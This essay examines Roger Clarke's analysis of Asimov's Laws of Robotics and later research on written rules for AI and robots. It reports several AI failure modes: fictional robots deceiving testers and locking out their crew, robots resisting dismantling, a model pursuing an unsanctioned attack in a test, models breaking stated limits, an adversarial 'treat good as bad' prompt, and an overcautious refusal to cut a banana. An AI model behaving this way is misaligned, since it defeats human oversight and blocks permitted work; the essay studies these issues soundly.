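# Roger Clarke on what Asimov's Laws of Robotics imply for designing and regulating information technology

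## Clarke's article and the laws it tested

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules of conduct that the American writer Isaac Asimov gave to the robots in his science fiction from the early 1940s onward. A robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. After Asimov died in April 1992, the Australian information systems scholar Roger Clarke went back through the stories. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) asked whether rules like these could reliably control real machines that act partly on their own.

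Clarke was then a senior academic at the Australian National University, where he worked from 1984 to 1995. He had already spent seventeen years in the computing industry, and he later returned to full-time consulting through his own company, Xamax, in Canberra (Clarke, 1995, *Roger Clarke's Personalia Page*). Much of his research concerned the social effects of computing. For instance, *Dataveillance by Governments* (Clarke, 1994) examined computer matching, the comparison of records about many people from several sources, as a technique of mass surveillance.

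Clarke's article appeared in two parts in the magazine *IEEE Computer*. In Part 1 (December 1993), he set out the laws and classified the problems they cause in the stories. In Part 2 (January 1994), he discussed Asimov's later revision, the "Zeroth Law" about humanity as a whole, and drew lessons for working technologists.

### The Three Laws

In substance the laws are these:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, nor "through inaction" let one come to harm.
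2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break either of the other two.

Most of the laws' effects come from their ranking. A robot must abandon a task if continuing would hurt someone, and nobody can order it to assist in a murder. It may defend itself against an attacker only by means that injure no one. Because obedience outranks survival, it apparently must also let people dismantle it when they tell it to, as Clarke pointed out.

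According to SFE's *Laws of Robotics*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of science fiction, Asimov said that his editor, John W. Campbell, formulated the laws during a conversation in December 1940. Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's stories. The First Law appeared alone in "Liar!" in May 1941, and all three first appeared together in "Runaround" in March 1942. Clarke calls them the 1940 laws, after the date of the conversation.

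### Why an engineer would read the stories

Clarke said he treated the stories as a thought experiment, following a design through to its consequences, rather than as literature. Asimov's account of his aims gives some support to that reading. He had grown tired of plots in which the robot destroys its maker, and in a 1980 essay quoted by the news service Inside Science he wrote that a robot should meet safety standards "as any other machine should". He therefore made the laws what Clarke calls intrinsic, meaning built in. Fictional engineers place them in the circuits of the robot's "positronic" brain, so that the robot should never even think of breaking one. Asimov then wrote many stories in which something goes wrong despite the laws.

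Clarke half concedes the obvious objection that the laws were a literary device. Asimov was pleased that they held just enough ambiguity to keep supplying him with plots, and a writer who needs plots will look for failures. The stories therefore cannot show how often a machine with such rules would misbehave. They can supply counterexamples, in which the rules as worded give a bad answer or none. A good counterexample does not depend on positronic brains being real, but the failure must come from the rules rather than from some piece of invented engineering, and the stories vary a good deal in whether it does.

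Clarke's second reason was that he thought the laws had gained such currency among roboticists and software developers that they shaped the field, "if only subconsciously". His evidence is thin. He cites Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, Unimate, in 1958. Engelberger traced his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager, and later asked Asimov to write the foreword to his robotics manual. This is good evidence that Asimov drew Engelberger into robotics, but it doesn't show whether the laws affected how anyone designed a robot.

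### What counted as a robot

Clarke's article defines robots broadly enough to interest readers of a computing magazine. A robot is programmable, so it is a computer; it has the mechanical capability to act on its surroundings, so it is a machine; and it is flexible, in that it can run a range of programs and handle materials in various ways. The definition does not require a humanlike body, or even a single body. Clarke expected many robots to consist of a processor in a safe place, communicating with sensors and motors elsewhere.

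On that view, much ordinary equipment counts as robotic. Clarke listed control systems for chemical plants and air conditioning, automated warehouses and computer-integrated manufacturing, and in Part 2 he added cash machines and traffic control. He argued that many computer systems of the day were "arguably robotic in nature already" and that people had to manage their effects at once. He also included data processing systems, because operations staff had lost much of their ability to question the machine's conclusions. This stretches his own definition, which distinguishes robots from devices that merely process data. But his concern was with complex behaviour that persists without human involvement, and a payroll or benefits system can behave that way without moving anything.

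### Where the laws break down

Clarke grouped the stories by the kind of problem they involve, starting with ambiguous wording. The First Law depends on "human" and "harm" but defines neither. In "Liar!" a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. The ambiguity of "human" is more dangerous because, as the characters in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985) realise, the laws mean whatever a robot's designers decide they mean. A manufacturer could have its robots recognise as human only people of a certain skin colour, height or accent without changing the text of the First Law, and an inspector who checked only that text would find nothing wrong. In a 1974 story, two robots that have learned to judge which humans are fit to give them orders decide that outward shape is irrelevant and that each is the fittest company available to the other.

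Better definitions would help with some of this but would not remove the need for judgment. In "Robbie", the first of the robot stories, the robot snatches a girl named Gloria out of the path of a tractor, knocking the breath out of her. Read strictly, the First Law forbids both hurting her and leaving her where she is, so the robot has to compare two harms. Clarke argues that nearly every useful action carries some risk to somebody, and that a robot unable to decide how much risk to tolerate would do nothing.

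The comparison gets harder when several people are involved. The First Law makes no provision for one terrorist who threatens many lives. Asimov usually had robots go by the number of people; one character explains that weighing talent or usefulness to society would take so long that the robot would stop working. Clarke replied that the probabilities behind such a calculation are mostly estimates, and therefore judgments. In the later novels, harm through action weighs more than harm through inaction, "in general", and the Third Law is stronger relative to the Second on worlds other than Earth. By that stage nobody could predict a robot's conduct from the text of the laws, because the text does not include the weights.

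### "Runaround": two rules in balance

*Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), the story in which all three laws first appeared, is the clearest case of deadlock. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are on Mercury, where only a failing bank of photocells protects them from the sun. They need selenium to repair it, so Donovan sends their robot, Speedy, to a pool of it seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back, and Donovan's plot of its position shows it circling the pool.

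Powell works out the cause. Each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, and the stronger potential wins. An order normally produces a stronger potential than danger does, so a robot will walk into danger when told to. But Speedy was an expensive model, and the manufacturer had strengthened its Third Law to protect the investment. Donovan had also given his order casually, as a routine errand, which made the Second Law potential weak. Carbon monoxide was seeping from the ground near the pool, and in Mercury's heat this gas attacks the iron in a robot's body.

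Let O be the strength of the order, which is the same everywhere, and D(r) the strength of the aversion to danger at distance r from the pool, which grows as r shrinks. The robot advances where O is greater than D(r) and retreats where O is smaller. With ordinary settings, O exceeds D(r) all the way to the pool. With a strong D and a weak O, the two are equal at some distance, where the robot can go neither forward nor back. It can still move sideways, so it circles the pool.

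The engineers first try to break the balance by increasing the danger. They have two older robots hurl jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide when heated, at the ground behind Speedy. Speedy retreats toward the engineers, then returns to its old path as the gas drifts off. The acid raised D and moved the point of balance outward, but only temporarily. Shouting new orders had also failed, since Speedy, its brain half disabled by the conflict, answered with scraps of Gilbert and Sullivan. Powell then uses the First Law, which outweighs the other two. He walks out into sunlight that his suit can withstand for only about twenty minutes, goes too far to get back alone, and calls for help. Speedy recovers and carries him to the shade.

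No part of Speedy was defective and nobody had meant any harm. The deadlock came from how the builders implemented the laws, not from the wording. As written, the Second Law outranks the Third, so a robot that applied them strictly would have walked up to the pool and corroded. The builders instead gave the laws strengths that could balance each other, then adjusted one of those strengths for commercial reasons. Their choice was understandable, since under a strict ranking any careless remark could send a machine as costly as a battleship to its destruction.

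Strict ranking would not have fully solved the problem either. Clarke observed that deadlock can occur within a single law, where ranking doesn't help, as when two people are in equal danger or give contradictory orders of equal force. In Asimov's later novels, an advanced robot breaks the deadlock by picking an option at random, which makes its conduct unpredictable. Clarke also noticed a gap that Asimov seems never to have explored. If a robot obeys an order to do nothing until called, and the laws are suspended in the meantime, an intruder can neutralise a robot guard by telling it to wait.

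### Checking, control and change

A manufacturer or regulator would have to find out whether a robot has the laws in its brain, while a novelist can simply declare it. "Little Lost Robot", which Asimov (1950) collected in *I, Robot*, is about how hard it is to find out. At a research base, robots keep dragging technicians out of radiation that is harmless to people for short periods but fatal to robots. The government secretly orders a few robots whose First Law lacks the inaction clause, so they may not harm a human but don't have to prevent harm. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin sees at once that such a robot could drop a heavy weight over a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then choose not to.

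When a physicist tells one of the altered robots to go lose itself, it hides among sixty-two identical robots that have the full First Law. Interviews fail to reveal which one it is. Calvin then has a weight fall toward a seated man, expecting only the normal robots to leap forward, but all sixty-three do, because the altered one is imitating the rest. When she tells them that electrified cables now lie in the way, all sixty-three stay put, because one of them has spread the argument that a robot destroyed on the way saves nobody. Calvin finally identifies the altered robot through a difference in training unrelated to the laws. The base had taught it physics, so it is the only one that can tell the supposedly deadly rays in the last test are harmless, and the only one that moves. Her tests of obedience to the First Law had all failed because the robot understood what she was testing for.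 Clarke took the story as proof that a partial implementation is dangerous and that somebody must audit robots, and he added hazards familiar to programmers, such as trapdoors and Trojan horses.

People can also lose control of robots while the laws are working as intended, because the First Law overrides any order that would lead to harm. In "Reason" (1941), a robot finds that it can hold an energy beam steadier than the human crew can, and shuts them out of the control room. Clarke read this as obedience to the First Law. If the robot's estimate is right, the crew are safer outside. The difficulty is that as a robot gets better at preventing harm, the law entitles it to overrule people more often.

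The last difficulty Clarke raises is keeping robots up to date. Asimov's manufacturer leases its robots rather than selling them so that it can withdraw old models within twenty-five years. Clarke doubted that real owners could reliably update their machines instead, because he estimated that modifying existing software is at least ten times harder than writing it afresh. Changing values pose a deeper problem, because the laws protect humans but ignore animals, plants and any other intelligent life, which a later culture might consider a serious mistake. That culture would have to find the old values before it could replace them, and Clarke expected designers to leave them implicit, with their effects scattered across the whole system and not confined to one replaceable module.

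He also claimed that old robots would resist destruction under the Third Law. This conflicts with his reading of the Second Law, which requires a robot to submit when a human orders it dismantled. The claim holds only for the later novels, where self-preservation is strong enough for a robot to question such an order.

Some of these problems seem to be of Asimov's own making. He could have defined "human", and a different manufacturer might not have strengthened Speedy's Third Law. The need to weigh one harm against another is harder to blame on how the laws were worded. Clarke ended Part 1 without deciding whether the weaknesses were specific to these three laws or "endemic to any set of laws regulating robotic behavior", and left that question for Part 2.

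## January 1994: why adding more laws does not secure control

In 1985, Asimov added another law to fix failures in the existing ones. Clarke began Part 2 by asking whether it had helped. He then wrote out all the laws that the stories seem to need, and came to doubt that any set would be enough.

### The Zeroth Law

The First Law protects individuals, so read strictly, it makes a robot protect one person even when that puts everyone else at risk, for instance from a deadly virus. Asimov had hinted at a wider duty in 1950, in a story about machines that manage the world economy. In *Robots and Empire* he made this duty the Zeroth Law, which says that a robot must not harm humanity as a whole or stand by while humanity comes to harm. It outranks the other three laws, so a robot may injure or kill someone if humanity's safety requires it.

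The robots in the novel work out the law themselves, without an engineer adding it. They observe that designers can already change what the laws mean by changing a robot's definitions, and reason that if people can modify the laws, perhaps robots can too.

Clarke thought "humanity" was too abstract to base a law on. A roboticist in the novel objects that nobody can point to humanity, whereas anyone can see an injury to a particular person. The word could mean all people taken together or something over and above them, like "the State", and a robot might act differently depending on which meaning it used. The robot in the novel replies that it can detect the hum of the whole population's mental activity, which a robot without telepathy could not do.

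Harm to humanity is also much harder to estimate than harm to an individual. One of the robots complains that the First Law deals with certainties and the Zeroth Law with probabilities. Clarke noted that harm to individuals is a matter of probability too, but he accepted the comparison. A robot that sees a tractor heading for a child has to predict the next few seconds, while under the Zeroth Law it may have to predict how whole populations will fare and weigh that guess against the life of the person in front of it.

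The robots adopt the law anyway, because they think they can judge such things better than anyone else. Clarke called this attitude paternalistic. In the later novels, a telepathic robot steers people toward solutions. Clarke read the laws as allowing it to erase the memories of anyone who learned of its powers, if that knowledge would harm the person. People end up safe, placid and stagnant without any robot breaking a law.

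Clarke further argued that the robots come to count themselves as human, and ultimately only themselves, but this goes too far. In *Robots and Empire*, the robots reject narrow definitions and count every member of the species *Homo sapiens* as human, in a passage Clarke had quoted in Part 1. The clearest case of robots ranking each other as the fittest humans comes from the 1974 story, written before the Zeroth Law existed. Still, a robot that interprets "humanity" for itself also decides whom it serves, and the text of the law does not limit that decision.

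### The extended set

Even four laws do not explain how Asimov's robots behave, so Clarke wrote out the others that the stories take for granted. The copy of the article on his website lacks the text of Laws Two and Three, but Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report on the risks and ethics of military robots, quote the set in full. In substance it runs:

- Meta-Law: a robot may not act unless its actions are subject to the laws.
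- Law Zero: it may not injure humanity, or let humanity come to harm through inaction.
- Law One: it may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm through inaction, unless this would violate a higher law.
- Law Two: it must obey human beings, and it must obey superior robots, except where an order conflicts with a higher law.
- Law Three: it must protect the existence of a superior robot, and it must protect its own, except where this conflicts with a higher law.
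- Law Four: it must perform its programmed duties, except where this conflicts with a higher law.
- Procreation Law: it may not take part in designing or making a robot unless the new robot is subject to the laws.

The Meta-Law covers the possibility that the laws are not in force. Asimov had written that a robot would stop working long before its First Law could fail. Clarke reasoned that this would require a high-level controller, something like a conscience, to detect possible violations and then report them or shut the robot down. But that controller could also fail, as could any further controller added to watch it. Clarke suspected that the Meta-Law might also create logical problems, because philosophers had already found such problems in languages that make statements about themselves. He concluded that, in practice, nobody can fully automate a robot's good behaviour, which always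 depends on someone outside the machine to design and maintain it.

Law Four gives robots standing duties. Under the original laws, a robot has nothing to do until somebody gives it an order, and constantly instructing a workforce of robots would be tiresome. Oddly, because this law ranks below self-preservation, a robot must abandon a standing duty to save itself but must continue the same job, despite the danger, if a person has just ordered it to.

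The clauses about superior robots are there because Asimov's laws cover how robots deal with people but not how they deal with each other. In several stories one robot supervises others. Without a further law, a human would have to order each subordinate to obey the supervisor, and the scope of that order would be open to dispute. The supervisor also needs protection, even if that means harm to a subordinate.

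The Procreation Law covers robots that build other robots. It binds only robots, and Clarke saw that human manufacturers would need a separate prohibition in ordinary law. Its rank is unclear because it comes last but, unlike Law Four, has no exception clause. If it ranks last, a person could order a robot to help build one not bound by the Laws, provided the robot foresaw no harm. If it is absolute, a robot could not help build such a machine even to save humanity.

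Clarke worried more about chains of command than about these details. In a tree, every robot answers to one superior and the robot at the top answers to nobody, so an error or a corrupt instruction at the top spreads to all the rest. He preferred what he called a lattice, in which another member can review and override even the most senior one, as a legislature, courts and voters can check a president. The extended set describes a tree, because it requires subordinates to obey and protect superior robots but has no clause requiring any robot to review another's decisions. Clarke said that further laws would be necessary, and he was unsure that human institutions were the right model for them.

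Clarke stated that even the extended set of laws would not always ensure appropriate behaviour, and that its complexity would worsen the existing problems and create new ones. He meant it more as a warning than as the attempt to "update and fix" Asimov's laws that Lin and colleagues describe.

### The poisoned milk

Clarke's most damaging example comes from Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957). A person orders one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it. Somebody drinks the milk and dies.

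Only the murderer knows both that the glass of milk contains poison and that someone is about to drink it. The robot that adds the chemical may know what the chemical is, but nobody has told it that anyone will drink the milk. The robot that serves the glass knows that someone will drink the milk, but thinks it is ordinary.

The extended set of laws does not change the outcome. Both robots are subject to the laws, as the Meta-Law requires. Law Two obliges each robot to carry out its order unless a higher law forbids it, and Law One can stop a robot only if the robot can tell that harm will follow. Neither robot's existence is threatened and neither is building another robot, so the laws covering those situations do not apply. A supervising robot that heard both orders could work out that harm would follow, but the set does not require robots to tell one another what they are doing or to ask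 what an order is for.

A character in the novel accuses roboticists of fraud for omitting the words "to its knowledge" from the First Law, which really forbids only the harm a robot knowingly does. Adding the words makes the law more accurate but does not stop a robot from unknowingly killing someone. If the law instead forbids all harm, foreseeable or not, a robot can never be sure that an act is lawful.

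A duty to share information might have prevented this murder, but the murderer could get around it by lying about the chemical or adding it by hand. In Lin and colleagues' example of the general method, one robot places dynamite, another attaches the cord, and a third lights it. None of this depends on fictional engineering. A human waiter who served the milk would be just as innocent, and the police would look for the person who gave the orders.

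### How far the conclusion holds

Clarke concluded that Asimov's stories, taken together, disprove the idea Asimov began with. He wrote that a set of rules cannot "reliably constrain the behavior of robots". Elsewhere in the article he was more cautious, calling some of the weaknesses "probably inherent in any set of laws".

Much depends on what "reliably" means. If it means without exception, one sound counterexample is enough, and the poisoned milk is one. If it means well enough for some purpose, as when an engineer calls a brake reliable, stories built around failures cannot settle the matter. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) suggests how strongly science fiction leans toward failure. It turned decisions faced by AI and robots in science fiction into test questions and compared the answers with human preferences. The fictional machines' decisions matched those preferences 21.2% of the time, while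 the answers of a language model given the same situations and no written rules matched 79.4% of the time.

Extending the conclusion to any set of rules takes a further argument, since a better list might close the gaps. Clarke's best argument is that, however well the rules are written, a machine has to interpret their words, usually knows only part of the situation, and can't itself guarantee that the rules are still working. Lin and colleagues likewise found it plausible that no finite set of rules can guarantee ethical behaviour where the range of possible actions is practically unlimited. They pointed out that soldiers' rules of engagement also cannot anticipate every situation, and so leave a good deal to the soldier's judgment.

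Armies still issue such rules, and legislatures pass vague statutes. "Reasonable care" is hardly better defined than "harm". Vague laws can still be useful because courts decide what the words mean in particular cases, higher courts correct them, and legislators can rewrite a statute that keeps producing bad results. Unlike a court, Asimov's robots must interpret the law immediately and alone, without hearing both sides, and they judge their own conduct with no appeal for the victim. The comparison supports Clarke's doubts about relying on built-in rules alone, but it gives no reason to think that rules fail when other people and institutions can interpret and correct them.

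### Written principles in current AI systems

Clarke expected that any real attempt to agree on laws for robots would produce "fuzzy generalities" rather than a specification that somebody could program. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that roboticists asked in 2009 about building in Asimov's laws answered that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have largely removed this obstacle because they take English as input. A developer can now give a machine general principles in plain words, and the result depends on how well the machine applies them.

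Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced its written principles for Claude in January 2026. The earlier document was basically a list, according to The Decoder, whereas the new one, *Claude's constitution*, explains the reasons for its principles and keeps rigid rules only as "hard constraints". Anthropic uses the text to generate training data, so it shapes the model itself. Anthropic argues that following rules rigidly can defeat their purpose, while good judgment can adapt to new situations, which is close to Clarke's diagnosis. It concedes that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate, and favours firm rules where errors would be very serious, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation.

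Clarke, however, treated judgment as one way people lose control, because a robot that must judge can also overrule its owner. Anthropic accepts that the model will judge and tries to train it to judge well, but whether the training works has to be measured.

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured part of this for robots with their ASIMOV Benchmark, which describes situations and asks a model whether a given instruction would be undesirable. Some questions start from photographs of homes and offices to which image software has added a hazard, such as a chainsaw. Others come from hospital injury reports or pose ethical dilemmas. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match people's. When the researchers add a "constitution" (a set of written rules) to the prompt, they ask the model whether the instruction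 violates it.

They ran the test in two modes. In the adversarial mode, they added a prompt telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still follow any constitution strictly. This shows how much the written rules help when the model's own sense of right and wrong has failed. The scores below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced.

| Rules supplied | Normal mode | Adversarial mode | Average |
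|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Best generated set (128 rules, ten amendments) | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal mode, Asimov's laws raised the model's agreement with people by only 1.5 percentage points and the best set of rules raised it by 4.1, so most of the agreement came from what the model had already learned. The rules mattered much more in adversarial mode. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model without rules, which had to answer a vaguer question, and a real attacker would not tell the model to respect its constitution. Still, the results suggest that written rules are more useful as a backup to judgment than as a replacement for it.

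The amendments are directly relevant to Clarke's doubts about adding laws. A language model invented a case that broke a rule, amended the rule to cover it, then repeated the process. For example, a strict First Law would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version required it to minimise harm. Ten rounds raised the average score of one generated set of 32 rules from 68.7% to 81.3%, but lowered the average for the Three Laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. The Three Laws' score probably fell because "minimise harm" depends more on the model's own idea of harm than a flat prohibition does. Most of the loss was in adversarial mode, where that idea is reversed.

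A rule's effect also depends on which model applies it. On the injury questions, the Three Laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% and raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0%.

Sermanet and colleagues say that a perfect constitution does not exist. In a live demonstration, their system refused to let someone cut a banana because its rules protected fragile items. They also discuss a robot ordered to deliver a cake that is really a bomb. They concede that no constitution would enable the robot to catch this if it has no trustworthy information about what it is carrying. The robot that served the poisoned milk also lacked that information.

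They propose a separate "safety brain" that checks commands before the robot's body carries them out, which is closer to Clarke's mutual checks than to a longer list of laws. They tested the checker on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already obtained a dangerous command. With a four-law version of Asimov's rules it scored 71.4%, and this rose to 100% after five rounds of amendments to the rules. But it also scored 100% without any such rules, when the prompt told it to reason step by step and to ignore claims that the situation was unreal. With only seven cases, the test is better evidence for having an independent check than for any particular rules.

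The benchmark also tests only whether a model judges an instruction correctly, not whether it acts on that judgment. Conduct needs separate study. In October 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined why a model called Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack during a cybersecurity test. For robots, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, found that models were better at recognising danger than at keeping to stated limits. The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. The researchers also showed models pictures and a robot's physical limits, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to objects the robot could safely handle. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. More reasoning time and training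 on such limits both helped.

Newer models still do not refuse unsafe instructions every time. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six models four unsafe instructions in October 2026, and four of the six, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. Developers also supplement a model's judgment with other safeguards. Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combines reasoning about safety with lower-level systems such as collision avoidance. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, argues that testing the model does not settle what a particular robot is permitted to do at a particular site.

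## What Clarke asked of system designers, from 1994 to 2026

Clarke concluded that built-in rules could not reliably control robots, but he thought Asimov's laws could still guide the people who conceive, build, test, run and maintain robotic systems, whether or not the machines contained any rules. "Do not injure a human being" becomes an instruction for an engineer, who has months to think about what "injure" means, can ask colleagues, and can change a design that turns out badly.

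This removes the need to program vague words, but it does not solve the problem of the poisoned milk. One firm may supply a system's sensors, another its software and a third its data, and perhaps none of them will know enough to foresee the harm.

Robin Murphy and David Woods, who study how people work with robots, later applied the First Law to people more explicitly than Clarke had. According to Ohio State University's *Want responsible robotics?*, their version forbids people to deploy a robot unless the "human-robot work system" meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Those standards apply to the people working with the robot as well as to the robot.

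### Whose interests count, and where the system ends

Asimov's laws protect everybody equally, with no priority for a robot's owner. Clarke contrasted this with ordinary information technology, where everyone assumes that the owner is the main beneficiary. Designers began consulting users in the 1980s, but mainly because this gave the owner a better return. Clarke wanted users and other affected people to have a voice in their own right. He pointed to consumer representatives who helped write the requirements for electronic payment systems, and to trade unions that negotiated over new technology at work.

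Designers can protect all humans equally, as Asimov's laws do, without giving them all an equal right to command. Under the Second Law, any human can countermand another's order, but a cash machine should not take instructions from passers-by. Murphy and Woods's second law instead has a robot respond to people "as appropriate for their roles".

Clarke (2023) warned in an engineering journal that designers may still think only of users and forget "usees", people who are affected by a system but never operate it. The article mentions bus-stop advertising panels with cameras that analyse the faces of people nearby, which makes everyone waiting for a bus a usee.

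A designer who considers these people also has to draw the system's boundary more widely. Clarke complained that programmers still thought of a computer as a closed box, long after telecommunications had linked it to other machines and organisations. He wanted them to include the operator who reads a dial, the manager who relies on a computer's summary to make a decision, and the surroundings of a cash machine, where the customer may not be safe. He also wanted designers to allow for change, because a model built for a criminal justice policy of punishment may later have to serve one of redemption.

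Clarke also asked designers to question whether a system should exist. Projects often go ahead because people presume they should do whatever is possible, whatever is more efficient, or whatever customers will pay for. He thought it inexcusable for professionals to follow such presumptions blindly, given how large the effects of their systems could be.

Clarke had already argued in a short note, *Economic, Legal and Social Implications of Information Technology* (1988), that the implications of technical work are part of the work. He compared technologists who confine their social concerns to unrelated spare-time activities with an arms dealer who helps out at the local Boy Scouts troop. He also argued that criticism can't be left to outsiders, because they need insiders to explain the technology. This is a good case for involving designers, but Clarke gave them no test for deciding when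 to refuse a project.

### Attachment, opposition and false authority

In Asimov's "Robbie", a girl becomes more attached to her robot than her parents would like. Clarke expected people to feel less affection for warehouse controllers and cash machines, but he noted that studies had found people identifying surprisingly strongly with ordinary computers. One of his sources was Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 paper on ELIZA, a simple program that imitated conversation.

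Users may credit a machine with abilities it lacks. Clarke thought that training was not enough to prevent this and that the interface itself had to show the machine's limits. It should make users keep exercising their own expertise, and it should not be worded with unwarranted authority. A diagnostic program could, for example, prompt the doctor to enter a diagnosis before displaying its own. Clarke was right that this advice went against designers' habits, because they usually try to save users effort and such a program takes longer to use.

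A little evidence suggests that design can change how people see a machine. Bryson (2026), in *Limits of Autonomy*, reported pilot results in which transparency about a robot helped people understand it better and made it seem less autonomous. It also increased their sense of human control, although people can feel in control of a robot without controlling it.

Clarke also expected opposition, some of it violent. Robots threaten jobs and profits, some people find humanlike machines repulsive, and others may think that people degrade themselves by building machines superior to them in some ways. Institutions could object too. Clarke cites a story in which the US Department of Defense suppresses a project to build the perfect robot soldier, because a robot with enough discretion to fight well would not put up with foolish commanders. His text credits the story to Asimov, but his reference list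 correctly names Algis Budrys.

Clarke advised technologists to anticipate such reactions and manage "project politics accordingly". This advice fits poorly with his demand that affected people have a legitimate voice, since opponents are sometimes right. A designer who takes that demand seriously would have to let some opponents change the design or stop it.

### Which decisions to automate

Clarke divided work between people and machines according to how structured each decision is. A decision is structured if a known procedure can settle it from defined data with defined relationships. For example, a lender can calculate a customer's disposable income and compare it with the repayments. Clarke considered most such decisions suitable for automation if the cost was acceptable, but warned that the procedure might later prove wrong for the purpose.

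An unstructured decision has no such procedure. Clarke (2014) gave a fuller account of the idea in *What Drones Inherit from Their Ancestors*, drawing on the work of Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of early AI. In an unstructured decision, the facts that could matter may be endless and the goal may be unclear, so someone has to interpret the situation before calculating anything.

Semistructured decisions fall in between. A person makes them, while a computer gathers and organises the data and lets the person try out strategies in a model. Clarke's 2023 article cites a system for assessing the severity of pneumonia in COVID-19 patients that its developers meant to support radiologists, not replace them.

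Clarke gave fault-finding as an example of unstructured work. In a 1955 story, one of Asimov's characters says that finding an unknown flaw in a machine is a job for a man, since nobody can tell a robot exactly what to look for. Clarke knew that expert systems had since taken over some diagnosis, but thought that finding a fault could still depend more on common sense than on technical knowledge. Elsewhere in Asimov's fiction, household robots clear away the evidence at a murder scene because nobody thought to tell them not to.

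Clarke thought decisions could move between these categories. Scientific progress turns unstructured decisions into structured ones, so any choice about what to automate is provisional. Structured decisions can also become unstructured when the world changes. His example was a family of viruses that mutates so quickly that a diagnostic support system's reference data cannot keep up, and eventually even the system's logic becomes dangerously inadequate.

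Suppose such a system compares a patient's test results with a table of known strains and picks a treatment by rule. While the virus is stable, the decision is structured. As the virus mutates, some samples match nothing in the table, and others match an old strain but behave differently from it. New entries will solve this if the laboratory can add them faster than the virus changes.

However, the virus may also change so much that the features the test measures no longer show which treatment will work. The rule connecting them is then wrong, and more data of the same kind will not fix it. The software has not malfunctioned, and its reports look the same as before. The hospital therefore needs people who watch the results to notice when the decision is no longer structured, and who can still diagnose patients without the system.

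People long disagreed about how far the boundary can move in the other direction. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty-five years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in an organisation. Clarke associated him with the view that all decisions are structured, or that unstructured decisions are just those for which nobody has found a procedure yet. Clarke emphasised that Simon's deadline had passed unmet, but that does not show that machines could never reach this capability.

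A better reply to Simon is that some decisions involve people who want incompatible things. Clarke included conflicts of values, along with complexity and uncertainty, among the features of decisions that should be reserved for humans. Better models may reduce uncertainty about how a prison sentence will affect an offender, but they cannot settle whether its purpose should be punishment or redemption.

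### Two reasons for keeping people in charge

Clarke argued that people should keep making unstructured decisions, though he admitted that they make mistakes too. One of his reasons was that properly trained people may make more right decisions than a machine, or fewer seriously wrong ones. They can recognise when the usual approach does not apply and consciously introduce value judgments.

His other reason, which he thought was perhaps more important, was that people prefer to submit to the judgment of their peers. If someone is going to make a serious mistake about their lives, they would rather it were "an understandably incompetent human" than "a mysteriously incompetent machine".

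The first reason is a claim about errors, so researchers can test it for each kind of decision, and it fails wherever the machine does better. The second does not depend on the machine being less accurate. Clarke called this preference "arational", but there is a rational case for it. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics argues that human errors are fairly predictable and limited, while a machine can be wrong far more dramatically. If so, it can be reasonable to accept more errors from a person in return for fewer disasters.

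But that defence is about errors, and would no longer persuade if machines became predictable. The remaining argument would be that people want to be judged by somebody who can understand their situation and answer for the result. Clarke gave no figures for how many people feel this way, and someone who has faced a prejudiced official might well prefer the machine.

### Complementary intelligence and degrees of autonomy

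In 1994, Clarke recommended "complementary intelligence" as the goal, meaning machines that do what people do badly and work alongside them. He found the idea in a 1932 story by John Wyndham, in which man and machine are "natural complements". He has traced his own use of it to 1989, when he also wrote of "silicon workmates".

Clarke has changed the name of this idea more than its content. Clarke (2019), in *Why the World Wants Controls over Artificial Intelligence*, called it "complementary artefact intelligence". Clarke (2022), in *The Re-Conception of AI*, a summary of the article he published the following year, gave it three characteristics: the machine performs intellectual functions that people perform poorly or not at all, does so within a system that includes people, and works well with both people and other machines. He called its combination with human intelligence "augmented intelligence",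 and used "augmented capability" for combinations that can also act physically.

Clarke usually argues for this goal by saying that the world already has eight billion human intelligences and gains little from copying them. This argument is weak, because many patients cannot see a doctor however many people there are, and a machine that merely matched a good doctor would be very useful to them. The argument about which decisions machines can be trusted with is stronger, and it does not depend on the number of people.

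The more useful addition, in 2023, was a scale of six levels of autonomy. In 1994, Clarke had recognised semistructured decisions as an intermediate case, but had said little about how much a machine should do on its own. At levels 1 to 3 of the 2023 scale, the machine supports a decision, for instance by analysing the options or recommending one, and a person is in charge. At levels 4 and 5, the machine takes the lead, but a person has some opportunity to influence the outcome. At level 6, nobody can control what the machine does.

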